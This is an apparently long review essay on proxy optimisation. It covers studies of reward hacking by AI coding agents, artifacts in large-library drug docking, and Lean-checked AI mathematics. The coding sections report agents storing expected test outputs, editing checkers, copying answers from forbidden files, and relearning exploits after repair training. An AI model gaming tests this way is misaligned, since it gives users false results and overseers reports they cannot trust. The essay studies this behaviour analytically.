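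Selection sometimes favoured a real exploit. On the same compiler task, one search produced a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later produced a program that stored the expected outputs of the visible tests, which passed 97% of those tests and none of the held-out ones. The search kept the second program because it had the higher proxy score, gaining 44 points on the proxy but losing 43 points of true value.

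For two of the three agents, the typical gap grew late in the search. In an earlier version of the project, which Zhao and colleagues include as an appendix, agents tried to speed up 43 small programs that run on graphics chips. The proxy was the speed of the small program alone, and true value was the speed of training a full AI model that used it. The share of tasks with a proxy gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Some of this difference may come from real gains too small to detect. Doubling the speed of an operation that takes 1% of the training time saves only 0.5% overall, which measurement noise could hide. The result also doesn't show that real gains became rarer, only that proxy gains outpaced them.

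Increasing search pressure with more capable models narrowed the gap, but increasing it by giving the same model more steps often widened it.

When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task but rose by 25 points on the C compiler task. They suggest that extra tests help an agent that has the necessary skill but lacked the feedback, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for it.

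### Exploit rates depend more on training than on ability

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) counted exploits directly by giving 13 models multi-step jobs such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Every job had an honest solution but also shortcuts, such as skipping a required check or copying the answer from a file the agent wasn't meant to use. Thaman logged every command and flagged exploits with fixed rules. A separate grader checked whether the result was correct, so a run could be flagged as an exploit even when its result was correct.

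Exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The table shows six of the models, with rates on the standard tasks and on harder versions.

| Model | Success rate | Exploit rate, standard tasks | Exploit rate, harder tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.2% | 4.6% | 9.7% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
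| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Ability explains little of this variation. Across all 13 models, success rates and standard exploit rates correlate at about 0.26, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's o3 succeeded about equally often, but only o3 exploited the tasks.

Training seems to matter more. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning, while V3 was trained mainly to imitate examples. R1-Zero used exploits 23 times as often. Thaman also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models used exploits more often when reinforcement learning on reasoning made up a larger share of their training than it did for related models from the same company. The related models differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning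 caused the difference.

How often agents exploit tests also depends on whether the task is fair. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) gave agents 154 difficult programming-contest problems and let them read and edit the visible tests. Nine problems were ambiguous because their tests rejected some correct answers or contradicted the problem statement. On the 145 clear problems, OpenAI's Codex exploited the tests once, Anthropic's Claude Code three times and Google's Gemini CLI once. On the nine ambiguous problems, the counts were four, three and two, respectively. When a test rejects correct answers, copying the expected output may be the only way to pass, so it's debatable how much such an exploit reduces true value.

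Gabor and colleagues then compared ten models in a common setup and found no clear trend over time. Anthropic's reasoning models exploited the tests less as they became more capable. The ranking of models also depended on the kind of problem. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had by far the highest rate of exploitation on clear problems, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates than it did on ambiguous ones.

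All of Thaman's models date from 2025 or earlier. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested nine newer models, none from OpenAI, on 20 fixes to large open-source projects, with three runs per task. Gui removed every copy of the real fix from the agent's environment, then counted attempts to find one, for example by looking for a later version of the code. Nearly every model made such attempts. The exception was Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui's rules flagged on only one task, a build problem where an engineer would normally inspect the system.

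Within model families, the results are mixed. On the nine other tasks from two of the three projects, Kimi K2.7 made no attempts, while the newer Kimi K3 made attempts on three. GLM 5.3 made attempts on three and its "flash" version on five. Developers usually give the "flash" label to faster and cheaper models. None of these attempts could succeed, so they are evidence of what the models tend to try, but not of any loss in true value. In the two runs that Gui describes in detail, the agent found nothing and went back to working out the fix itself.

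### Exploit rate, average gap and worst error

These studies use different measures, which can rank the same models in opposite orders. Suppose model A exploits the tests on 1% of its tasks, passing every visible test and no held-out tests, and writes perfect programs for the rest. Model B never exploits the tests, but its pass rate is always 10 points lower on held-out tests than on visible ones. A has the higher exploit rate and the larger maximum gap, but its average gap is 1 point, compared with 10 for B.

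Zhao and colleagues found something similar in their experiment with graphics chips. Claude Opus 4.5 improved only the proxy on 84% of tasks, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex. However, GPT-5.1-Codex had the larger average gap, though that average is quite uncertain. The exploit rate measures how often to distrust a model, while the gap measures how much worse its programs are than they look.

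The tail theorems concern the third quantity, the size of the largest errors, and none of these studies estimates a tail index. A pass rate lies between 0% and 100%, so the error can't exceed 100 points and its distribution is light-tailed by definition. Even with this bound, the exploit on the C compiler task outranked a legitimate but imperfect program. Speed gains on graphics chips have no such limit, but Zhao and colleagues report averages and not the shape of the tail.

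The measured error can't exceed 100 points, but that limit doesn't apply to the actual harm. A program that prints nothing and one that deletes its user's files both score zero on a held-out suite. If a few exploits do far more damage than the rest, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang worried, you couldn't tell from pass rates.

### The claim that exploitation grows with capability

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* proposes the Proxy Compression Hypothesis to explain why reward hacking "gets worse as models get smarter". People's goals have many aspects, and a score compresses them into one number, so very different behaviours can receive the same score. For example, a working compiler and a list of memorised outputs can both pass a test suite. Strong optimisation then pushes a model towards whichever of these behaviours is easiest. Models and their evaluators also adapt to each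 other during training, which can preserve their shared blind spots.

The survey's most direct evidence that the problem grows with capability is about sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. It cites an evaluation of twelve models in which sycophantic biases increased with model capacity, and attributes this to larger models being better at inferring what a user believes. It also cites Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves and similar curves for training directly on preferences, but these show errors growing with more optimisation, not with more capable models. In other experiments in the survey, models progressed from simple exploits to serious ones, such as tampering with their own reward. This is evidence that exploits generalise, but the experiments don't compare weaker models with stronger ones.

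The comparisons of coding agents don't support a general increase either. But the agents are finished products whose developers trained them in different ways. A fairer test would train models of several sizes identically on a reward with known flaws.

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) rewarded Qwen coding models for passing an incomplete test suite with three known exploits, and measured true value with a complete suite. By the end of training, exploits made up 8% of solutions from the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 48% at 7 billion and 65% at 14 billion. In this experiment, exploitation grew with capability. The smallest model was probably too weak to discover the exploits or learn them reliably.

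Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) reported a less regular result from a similar experiment in *Countdown-Code*. They trained models on an arithmetic puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model submits its answer as code and can also change the code that checks it, so it can earn the reward without solving the puzzle. Of eight models they trained directly with reinforcement learning, only two learned to exploit the checker, and one of those had just 3 billion parameters.

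Khalifa and colleagues then trained the models that hadn't learned exploits to imitate 15,599 solutions by o4-mini, about 190 of which were exploits. During the reinforcement learning that followed, two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters reached exploit rates of 80% to 90%, while two smaller ones stayed below 20%. Size alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, because Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters hardly ever used an exploit, and Llama 3.2 with 3 billion reached about 80% when at least 5% of the examples were exploits. Smaller models may need more examples of exploits.

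The survey's claim therefore has some support for models trained against a flawed reward, but little for the models that developers release. Both findings can be true if developers repair some of the damage before release.

### When honest progress becomes expensive

Thaman argues that agents exploit a test when doing so is easier than solving the task, and The Proxy Compression Hypothesis makes a similar argument. If that is right, exploits should become more common as tasks get harder, even if the exploits stay the same. A more capable model should exploit the test for a given task less often, but not necessarily the test for a task that is hard for that model.

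Selection alone produces part of this effect. When a task is hard, fewer programs pass by solving it, so false passes make up a larger share of all passes. Someone who keeps a passing program is therefore more likely to get one that exploits the tests, even if the agent writes such programs no more often than on easier tasks.

Agents also used exploits more often on harder tasks. Thaman's harder versions used more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks, but left the shortcuts unchanged. The median honest solution needed 23 tool calls instead of 12. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, which is very unlikely to be chance, although the individual increases for models that started near zero could be. Exploits were also much more common in chains of five steps than in chains of four. The fifth step is the first one that a hidden test checks, so agents could no longer verify their own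 work.

Thaman made exploits harder by restricting which files agents could read, protecting the grading code and checking each step more strictly. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. Agents could mostly complete these tasks without exploits, so they had often used exploits they didn't need.

In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) varied difficulty more finely, though in text games instead of coding tasks. They planted exploits in three puzzles, such as a file containing the solution, and ran five models ten times at each of five difficulty levels. Exploit rates mostly rose with difficulty. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves an honest player needs, but doesn't make the planted exploits harder to find. When the researchers made the exploits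 harder to find, models used them less. Some of the counted exploits may be harmless curiosity, since opening the solution file counts even if the model doesn't use it.

They also compared 12 models on 21 games. The correlation between exploit rate and the rate of honest wins is about 0.33, but it falls to 0.08 without the weakest model. Again, general ability predicts little about the exploit rate, although task difficulty matters.

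Gui also found more attempts to find the answer on harder tasks, but measured difficulty by how much a model's reward varied between runs. Reward varies little on tasks that models always solve or always fail, so high variation indicates tasks at the edge of their ability. Zhao and colleagues measured difficulty by the length of the reference program. Gaps reached 100 points for programs above 25,000 lines and 21 points for those below 10,000. However, length explains only about a fifth of the variation in the gaps, and most of these gaps came from unfinished work.

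The experiments that track models during training fit the cost argument less well. In Beigi and colleagues' main run, the share of solutions that passed the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while the share that passed the incomplete tests rose to 86%. Exploits didn't consistently make up at least a quarter of solutions until about step 164. Before that, the model had started to write more programs that passed the incomplete tests but only some of the complete ones. True value therefore began to fall because of overfitting, before exploits became common.

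The order of events supports the idea that exploits take over once legitimate progress stops. But if exploits were only a substitute for solutions the model couldn't find, true value would level off instead of falling. Khalifa and colleagues saw both patterns. Some of their models started using exploits when their true reward plateaued, while others stopped producing correct solutions that they had already been finding.

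Shang and colleagues' simplified training model offers a possible explanation. In this model, an answer that is already common gains faster than a rare one with the same reward. Suppose 1.2% of answers are exploits that receive the full reward. On an easy problem that the model solves 30% of the time, training initially strengthens the correct answer 25 times as fast as the exploit. On a hard problem that it solves 0.1% of the time, training initially strengthens the exploit 12 times as fast as the correct answer. Unlike the solution to a single puzzle, the same exploit works on every problem, so a model that learns it on hard problems could start using it on problems it used to solve. Neither team tested this explanation.

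When Khalifa and colleagues removed the 190 examples of exploits from the imitation data, the model that had been most prone to exploits used almost none throughout reinforcement learning. Its true reward reached about 0.78, the highest in any of their conditions. The puzzles were just as hard and the checker was just as easy to alter, so the difficulty of making progress honestly can't be enough to cause exploits by itself. The model also has to produce exploits often enough at the start for training to strengthen them.

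Beigi and colleagues' smallest model is another exception. It used the fewest exploits, even though honest progress was probably hardest for it. The difficulty of the honest solution matters only relative to the difficulty of the exploit, and a weak model may be unable to manage either. If so, exploits should be most common when a model is capable enough to find the exploit but not to solve the task reliably.

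### Why a low exploit rate can mislead

Developers know about many of these exploits and train models not to use them. Gui suggests that Anthropic has fixed a habit that users reported in earlier Claude models. A low exploit rate may therefore reflect a fix that may cover less than it seems to.

Beigi and colleagues tested whether such a repair lasts. They took a model that used exploits in about 40% of its solutions and started rewarding it for passing the complete tests. The rate fell to 6% within 20 steps. After 80 steps, they switched back to the flawed reward, and the rate returned to 25% within 22 steps. It had originally taken 164 steps to reach that level. Throughout the training on complete tests, the model could still explain how the exploits worked when asked. In other runs, the researchers blocked two of the three exploits, and the model switched to the remaining one. A model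 trained against known exploits can therefore look safe on a benchmark that contains them and still be quick to exploit a new flaw.

Detectors also make mistakes in both directions. In Gabor and colleagues' tests of the three commercial agents, 14 programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Human reviewers classified seven of them as exploits, three as crude rules of thumb that happened to fit the tests, and four as honest attempts with a mistake. Three other programs by Claude Code relied on such rules of thumb but also passed the held-out tests. Some exploits failed even the visible tests, so a researcher who looked only at passing programs would have missed them.

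Thaman checked 50 runs that the automatic rules hadn't flagged and found no exploits. With a sample that small, the true rate of missed exploits could still be as high as about 6%, which is higher than the measured exploit rate of most of the models. Missed exploits would bias the comparison if stronger models use subtler exploits, which is likely if developers penalise the obvious ones.

Finally, the exploit rate on a fixed benchmark can fall because newer models solve more of its tasks, even if they are just as likely to exploit the ones they can't solve. Suppose every model exploits 20% of the tasks it can't solve. A model that solves 40% of the benchmark then exploits 12% of its tasks, while one that solves 90% exploits only 2%. The stronger model's rate would rise to 12% if it were given harder tasks and could solve only 40% of them. Gabor and colleagues say they can't rule out this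 explanation for the decline among Anthropic's models.

Gui's result for Claude Opus 4.8 is some evidence against it, because Gui chose tasks at the edge of what current models can do and the other models often looked for the answer. The evidence would be stronger if Gui had reported how many of the tasks Opus 4.8 could solve.

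## Drug candidates ranked by docking programs

In drug discovery, researchers have made the same kind of search hundreds of times larger, and they can measure in a laboratory how good its top candidates are. Experiments on AI models mostly can't provide this test.

Many drugs work by binding to a pocket in a protein. A docking program takes a three-dimensional model of the pocket, tries a molecule in many positions and shapes, and estimates the energy of each fit. The estimate includes the electrical attraction between the molecule and the pocket, and the energy needed to strip water off the molecule. The best estimate becomes the molecule's docking score. In *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands*, Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues (2026) looked for molecules that bind to a receptor in the immune system. Their program tried about 580,000 arrangements of each molecule.

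Chemical suppliers now offer billions of molecules that they have never made but could make to order. Researchers run a docking program on such a library, order some of the high-scoring molecules and measure how tightly they bind. The docking score is the proxy, measured binding is the true value, and the size of the library is the search pressure.

Docking has to be fast, so it can't be very accurate. *Ten quick tips to perform meaningful and reproducible molecular docking calculations* warns that the scores are only estimates of binding and often ignore entropy. The scores can also be on the wrong scale. In *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026), one molecule scored better than −83 kilocalories per mole (lower is better), but its measured binding corresponds to about −9. Researchers therefore count hits, which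 are tested molecules that bind more tightly than some cut-off, and report the hit rate instead of calculating an error for each molecule.

### Artifacts in larger libraries

Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors. They drew 30 random subsets of the results at each size, from 100,000 molecules to over a billion. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved by a roughly constant amount each time the library grew tenfold, with no sign of levelling off.

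An exponential tail would produce this pattern. If better scores are counted as higher and the chance of exceeding a score s falls like e^(−s/c), the molecule ranked k-th out of n scores about c × log(n/k), so multiplying n by ten adds about 2.3c at every rank. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example with an exponential error, true value rose to a plateau. In laboratory tests on two of the receptors, hit rates also rose with the score and then leveled off. The match may be a coincidence, because Lyu and colleagues measured the tail of the scores, not of the errors.

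The best scores improved faster than the rest. Lyu and colleagues inspected the top-scoring molecules and traced their high scores to flaws in the program and its inputs. Some molecules would have to bend into strained shapes to fit the pocket. For others, the program underestimated the energy needed to strip water from them, or used the wrong tautomer, a version of the molecule with a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. Among 1.3 billion molecules docked against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 had the wrong tautomer. The artifacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

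Lyu and colleagues distinguish these artifacts from ordinary errors. Ordinary errors somewhat inflate the scores of many molecules throughout the ranking, while artifacts are rare and concentrated at the top, like the exploits in the example with one in 10,000 drafts. Researchers usually test a docking setup on known binders before a large screen, but these tests include too few molecules to reveal a rare artifact. The flaws also differ between proteins, so fixing them for one protein doesn't help much with the next.

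Suppose 0.001% of molecules are artifacts that outrank everything else, and a laboratory tests the top 100. A library of a million molecules contains 10 artifacts, which take up 10% of the tests. A library of a billion contains 10,000, which fill all 100. Artifacts are equally common in both libraries, but they take up more of the tests in the larger one because the number of tests stays fixed. A laboratory that tested one molecule in 10,000 would spend 10% of its tests on artifacts in either case.

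Lyu and colleagues also simulated this by mixing ordinary molecules, whose scores followed a normal distribution, with a small share of artifacts that tended to score better. They drew the artifacts' scores from either an extreme-value distribution or a uniform one. In both cases, artifacts came to dominate the top of the list as the library grew. The uniform case shows that this can happen even when errors are bounded, as in the drafts example.

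Their remedy is to spread the tests across ranks. A laboratory that can test 100 molecules takes 20 from the top 100, 20 from ranks 101 to 1,000, and so on, with the last 20 from ranks 100,001 to 1,000,000. In the simulation, this cut the share of artifacts among the tested molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50% for larger libraries. In the example with a billion molecules, the 10,000 artifacts fill the first three groups, so 60 of the 100 tests are wasted. If one in five of the other 40 molecules binds, the laboratory gets eight hits instead of none. Testing also lets the laboratory discard the failures, which someone who keeps only the highest scorer can't do.

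The remedy works best if molecules far down the list are about as likely to bind as those near the top. That isn't true for every protein. For AmpC, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin-like antibiotics, Mailhot and colleagues put the start of the hit-rate plateau at about the top 1 in 250,000, which is only the top 4,000 molecules in a library of a billion. In the example, the 40 tests that avoid the artifacts would all go to molecules ranked below the plateau.

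### Laboratory tests of larger libraries

More artifacts don't necessarily make the results worse. Liu and colleagues directly compared the hits from a large and a smaller library in *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025). Mailhot and colleagues then made a similar comparison with a still larger library, and Rachman and colleagues made one with a different protein, the cannabinoid-2 receptor.

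| Protein | Molecules in each library | Molecules tested | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AmpC | 99 million and 1.7 billion | 44 and 1,521 | Hit rate doubled |
| AmpC | 1.7 billion and 13.2 billion | 187 and 187 | 11 and 27 strong inhibitors |
| Cannabinoid-2 receptor | 7 million and 2.6 billion | 34 and 290 | Hit rate of about 17% in both |

Liu and colleagues also found more potent inhibitors in the larger library, and about 50 times as many inhibitors in total. Most of that increase came from testing 35 times as many molecules. The comparison's weak point is that only 44 molecules from the smaller library were tested. When Liu and colleagues drew smaller samples from their 1,521 results, the hit rate stabilized only after several hundred tests. If the true hit rate were 10%, testing 44 molecules would usually produce between one and eight hits, a measured rate of 2% to 18%.

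The second AmpC comparison avoids this problem by using equal numbers of molecules, 187 from each library. Mailhot and colleagues found 27 inhibitors that work at concentrations below 13 micromolar (lower means more potent) in the set from the larger library and 11 in the set from the smaller one. If the libraries were equally good, a difference this large would occur only about 1% of the time. The larger library's most potent inhibitor was also almost four times as potent as the smaller library's, at 220 nanomolar compared with 860. But the two sets were chosen somewhat differently. The molecules from the smaller library were the highest scorers that the team had tested, and some were probably artifacts. Those from the larger library were spread across all scores above a threshold.

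The cannabinoid results only partly support Rachman and colleagues' claim that both hit rate and potency improved with library size. The overall hit rate didn't change, and was higher only among the better-scoring molecules. The best molecule from the larger library bound over 14 times as tightly as the best from the smaller one, but the best of 290 molecules will usually beat the best of 34 even if the libraries are equally good. Ten of the 290 molecules from the larger library (3.4%) had a binding constant of 1 micromolar or better, as did at least one of the 34 from the smaller library (2.9%).

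At least eight of the larger library's hits measurably changed the receptor's activity, while none of the smaller library's did. At the larger library's rate, 34 tests would produce only about one such molecule, so finding none isn't surprising. Rachman and colleagues acknowledge that they tested too few molecules from the smaller library. They also docked the two libraries against different states of the receptor. In a third screen, they docked 1.6 billion molecules against the state used for the smaller library and confirmed 16 hits among 151 tested molecules, or 11%. But that screen tried only a quarter as many arrangements of each molecule, and they didn't follow up all the promising molecules.

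The evidence that larger libraries give better results therefore comes mainly from AmpC, which Brian Shoichet's laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, has studied for many years. The laboratory also ran the cannabinoid screens.

These tests also don't measure what happens when someone takes the highest scorers, because chemists filter the list first. In the 2.6-billion-molecule screen, 164 million molecules passed the minimum score. Further filters, including rules about how a molecule should sit in the pocket and which contacts it should make, left about 75,000. Rachman and colleagues grouped these into 4,839 families of similar molecules, inspected them by eye and ordered 327, of which the supplier made 290. Their earlier screens also removed molecules with strained shapes, one of the artifacts that Lyu and colleagues had found.

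In the AmpC screens, the researchers ordered only molecules that carry a negative charge, because AmpC binds almost nothing else. This rule also removed some artifacts. Of the 727 molecules in the top-scoring group of the 1.7-billion-molecule screen, fewer than 4% lacked the right charge, and most of those were artifacts. The results that improved with library size therefore came from docking combined with chemical knowledge.

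### How the top can get worse while the results improve

Mailhot and colleagues looked at hit rates from three earlier large screens. They recommend a threshold of roughly the top 1 in 100,000 molecules and say that artifacts start to appear beyond the top 1 in a million. Both figures are fractions of the library, so the ranks they correspond to depend on the library's size.

In a library of 99 million molecules, the one ranked 50th is in the top 1 in 2 million. In a library of 1.7 billion, the 50th molecule is in the top 1 in 34 million, where artifacts are more common. The molecule ranked 5,000th moves from the top 1 in 20,000 to the top 1 in 340,000, where hit rates are higher and artifacts are still rare. Lyu and colleagues' finding about the top 100 and Liu and colleagues' doubled hit rate can therefore both be right.

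As libraries grow, the region with artifacts reaches further down the list, from the top 1,700 molecules in a library of 1.7 billion to the top 13,200 in one of 13.2 billion and the top million in one of a trillion. A laboratory could avoid this region by always choosing molecules between the top 1 in 100,000 and the top 1 in a million. But if larger libraries contain the same mix of molecules, it would get the same range of scores from every library, so a larger library would give it more candidates but not better ones on average. To find better candidates by docking more molecules, it has to pick out the real binders among the artifacts.

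Docking scores still help distinguish inhibitors from inactive molecules among high-scoring candidates. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* examined 1,293 high-scoring AmpC candidates, of which 247 were real inhibitors. A randomly chosen inhibitor had a better docking score than a randomly chosen inactive molecule about 76% of the time. Two newer AI models did worse, at 68% for Boltz-2 and about 60% for AlphaFold 3.

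### Filtering with a second scoring method

A different scoring method will probably have different flaws, so a molecule that scores too well because of one method's flaws is unlikely to do so under another. In *Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking*, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by first rescoring over 1,400 AmpC candidates that the laboratory had already tested, using a method that treats the surrounding water differently. According to *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024), a post on the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments, most of the real inhibitors clustered together when the researchers plotted the two scores against each other. Of the 268 molecules outside the cluster, 262 were inactive. About a fifth of the high-scoring AmpC candidates were inhibitors, so a random group of 268 would have contained about 50 inhibitors instead of six.

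They then applied the second method to 128 previously untested molecules with very high scores. It flagged 39 as likely artifacts, and none of those inhibited AmpC. Of the other 89, 51 (57%) did. That is a much higher hit rate than for the AmpC candidates overall, although the studies may have used different cut-offs. The very top of the list therefore contains both excellent candidates and artifacts, and at least for this enzyme, a second score can tell many of them apart.

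More computation didn't always make a better filter. One slower method recognised at most 24 of the 39 artifacts and wrongly flagged nine real inhibitors as artifacts. Another, which calculates binding energy through detailed simulations, recognised 37 and flagged no real inhibitors. It takes far more computing time than docking, so it is practical only for a short list of candidates.

Filtering can also discard good molecules. Wu and colleagues applied the fast method to the top 165,000 to 500,000 molecules from screens against other proteins, and it flagged between 7% and 19% of them. It flagged no strong binders for six of the proteins, but for each of three others it would have discarded one potent molecule. These shares are hard to reconcile with Lyu and colleagues' observation that artifacts almost disappear beyond the top 100,000. Either some artifacts are harder to spot by inspection,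 or the filter flags many molecules that aren't artifacts.

Sindt, Bret and Rognan (2025), in *On the Difficulty to Rescore Hits from Ultralarge Docking Screens*, applied eight rescoring methods to the tested molecules from ten successful screens of very large libraries. None of the methods reliably separated binders from inactive molecules across all ten. This result is much less encouraging than Wu and colleagues', probably because the task was harder. Wu and colleagues wanted to remove artifacts, which stand out when two methods disagree strongly, whereas Sindt and colleagues wanted to identify every inactive molecule, including those that docking overrates only a little. Chemists had also chosen Sindt and colleagues' molecules for testing, and had probably already removed the obvious artifacts. A second score can remove many artifacts, but it leaves most of the ordinary error. Even in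 Wu and colleagues' test, 43% of the molecules that passed the filter were inactive.

### Molecules designed to score well

The molecules in a library don't depend on the docking program's flaws. Generative models, which propose new molecules, can learn from the docking scores and produce more of whatever scores well. This directs their search, so they should find the program's flaws faster than screening a library does.

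Early generative models weren't good enough for this to matter. *We Should at Least Be Able to Design Molecules That Dock Well* (2020) found that the models it tested generally couldn't beat the top-scoring molecules in an existing library. *Searching for High-Value Molecules Using Reinforcement Learning and Transformers* (2023) reported that models trained on docking scores designed chemically trivial molecules with very high scores, which it calls reward hacking.

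In *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, Guo and Schwaller (2024) trained a generative model called Saturn to produce molecules with the highest possible docking scores against a bacterial protein. After only 10,000 scored molecules, its best scores were about as good as those that other methods had reached with up to 400,000. But its top-scoring molecules were heavy and greasy. Such molecules tend to dissolve poorly and stick to many proteins, so they rarely make good drugs. The other methods had the same problem. The top molecules from three of them averaged between 0.22 and 0.32 on a standard 0-to-1 measure of how closely a molecule's properties resemble those of known drugs.

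Guo and Schwaller then multiplied the docking score by the drug-likeness score, a score for ease of synthesis, and a check on whether another program could find a way to make the molecule. The reward was the fourth root of the product, so a molecule with a near-zero score on any one measure got almost no reward, however well it docked. Average drug-likeness among the good dockers rose to between 0.67 and 0.79. But with 1,000 scored molecules, Saturn found only four to seven distinct good dockers on average, compared with 24 to 49 when the reward included only docking and the check for a way to make the molecule. Part of this drop occurred because the goal was harder, but the drop also suggests that many of the high docking scores had depended on properties that make a molecule a poor drug.

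Saturn was trained to raise drug-likeness scores, so its better scores aren't independent evidence of quality. *Token-Mol 1.0* (2024) has a more independent check. It trained a generative model on scores from one docking program, with a minimum drug-likeness requirement, and then scored some of the resulting molecules with two other programs. Molecules from the end of training scored best in all three. The improvement can't have come only from flaws peculiar to the first program, although docking programs may share some flaws, such as a preference for greasy molecules.

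Generative models can still find many high scorers within such limits. In *PMO-Dock*, Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues (2026) gave four generative methods a budget of 3,000 scored molecules per protein. They counted a molecule as a hit only if it docked well enough and met minimum standards for drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. On two proteins set aside for the final test, 46% and 65% of the molecules from one method, Saturn, were hits, considerably more than the other three methods achieved. Some tasks also reward the difference between a molecule's scores against two similar pockets. A greasy molecule that scores well against both gains little from this reward, which removes one common exploit without anyone having to describe it.

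Saturn needed only thousands of molecules to reach bad ones, while artifacts become a serious problem for libraries only at around a billion. This difference may arise because the makers of libraries restrict them in advance, rather than because directed search is worse than selection. Mailhot and colleagues' library, for example, excluded very greasy molecules and those with more than 29 non-hydrogen atoms, so most of the molecules that the unrestricted generative models favoured could never have appeared in it.

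The artifacts in the libraries mostly don't bind, so they are errors about binding itself, whereas greasy molecules may well bind but fail as drugs for reasons the docking score leaves out. A proxy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model similarly omits some of what people value. None of these generative studies made and tested the molecules, so we don't know whether directed search produces a larger share of false binders than screening a library does.

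## AI research results, with and without exact checks

Chemists can test only a few hundred of the molecules a search ranks highly, but a computer can check every step of a mathematical proof. If someone writes the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the axioms. A wrong proof fails however convincing it looks, so a search gains nothing by producing one. In the autumn of 2026, AI systems produced many results that passed this check, including some that experts had thought out of reach.

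### Hundreds of open problems

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt that told it to produce a full solution even if the problem was open. The average solution took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. By that count, the model fully solved about 6% of the problems it tried.

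Some of the improvements are large. The best known method for multiplying two n-by-n matrices used to take about n^2.37 steps, and the new one takes about n^2.25. For matrices with a million rows, that is about a fifth as many steps, ignoring constant factors. Constant factors matter in practice, and nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster on a real computer.

Three weeks later, OpenAI released a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions that each involve three variables. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, any algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed c above zero. If c were 0.1, every ten extra variables would double this minimum. The exponent in the new algorithm's running time grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so the hypothesis is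 false. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a proof checked in Lean, and that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

Researchers had long assumed the hypothesis was true, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* notes. A human judge rating thousands of claimed results would probably have ranked its disproof near the bottom, because claims to overturn a basic assumption are usually wrong. An exact check lets a searcher accept a correct result even when it seems implausible.

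These results also suggest that true value may be heavy-tailed in mathematics, though nobody has measured the tail. One theorem of this kind can matter more than hundreds of routine papers, whereas Aouad and colleagues found no long upper tail of quality among ordinary chatbot responses.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean checks that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended claim. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A formal version that allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

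That mistake can't produce a false success, because no proof of a false statement will pass. Mistakes that make the statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If the formal version also required c to be smaller than a, it would be trivially true, and a search would prove it at once. An AI system that writes both the statement and the proof, and keeps whatever passes, is therefore more likely to keep this kind of mistake.

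For some theorems, a proof is also evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the difficult ones, but considers the proof by far the best evidence that the definitions are correct. A wrong definition would probably leave a real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove.

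About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code. Buzzard counts 290 theorems with code, and for around 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. Treating every paper with Lean code as fully checked would therefore be wrong about one time in eight. One paper, for example, proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI hadn't said that the code covered every main result, and Buzzard knows of no reason to expect problems with the rest.

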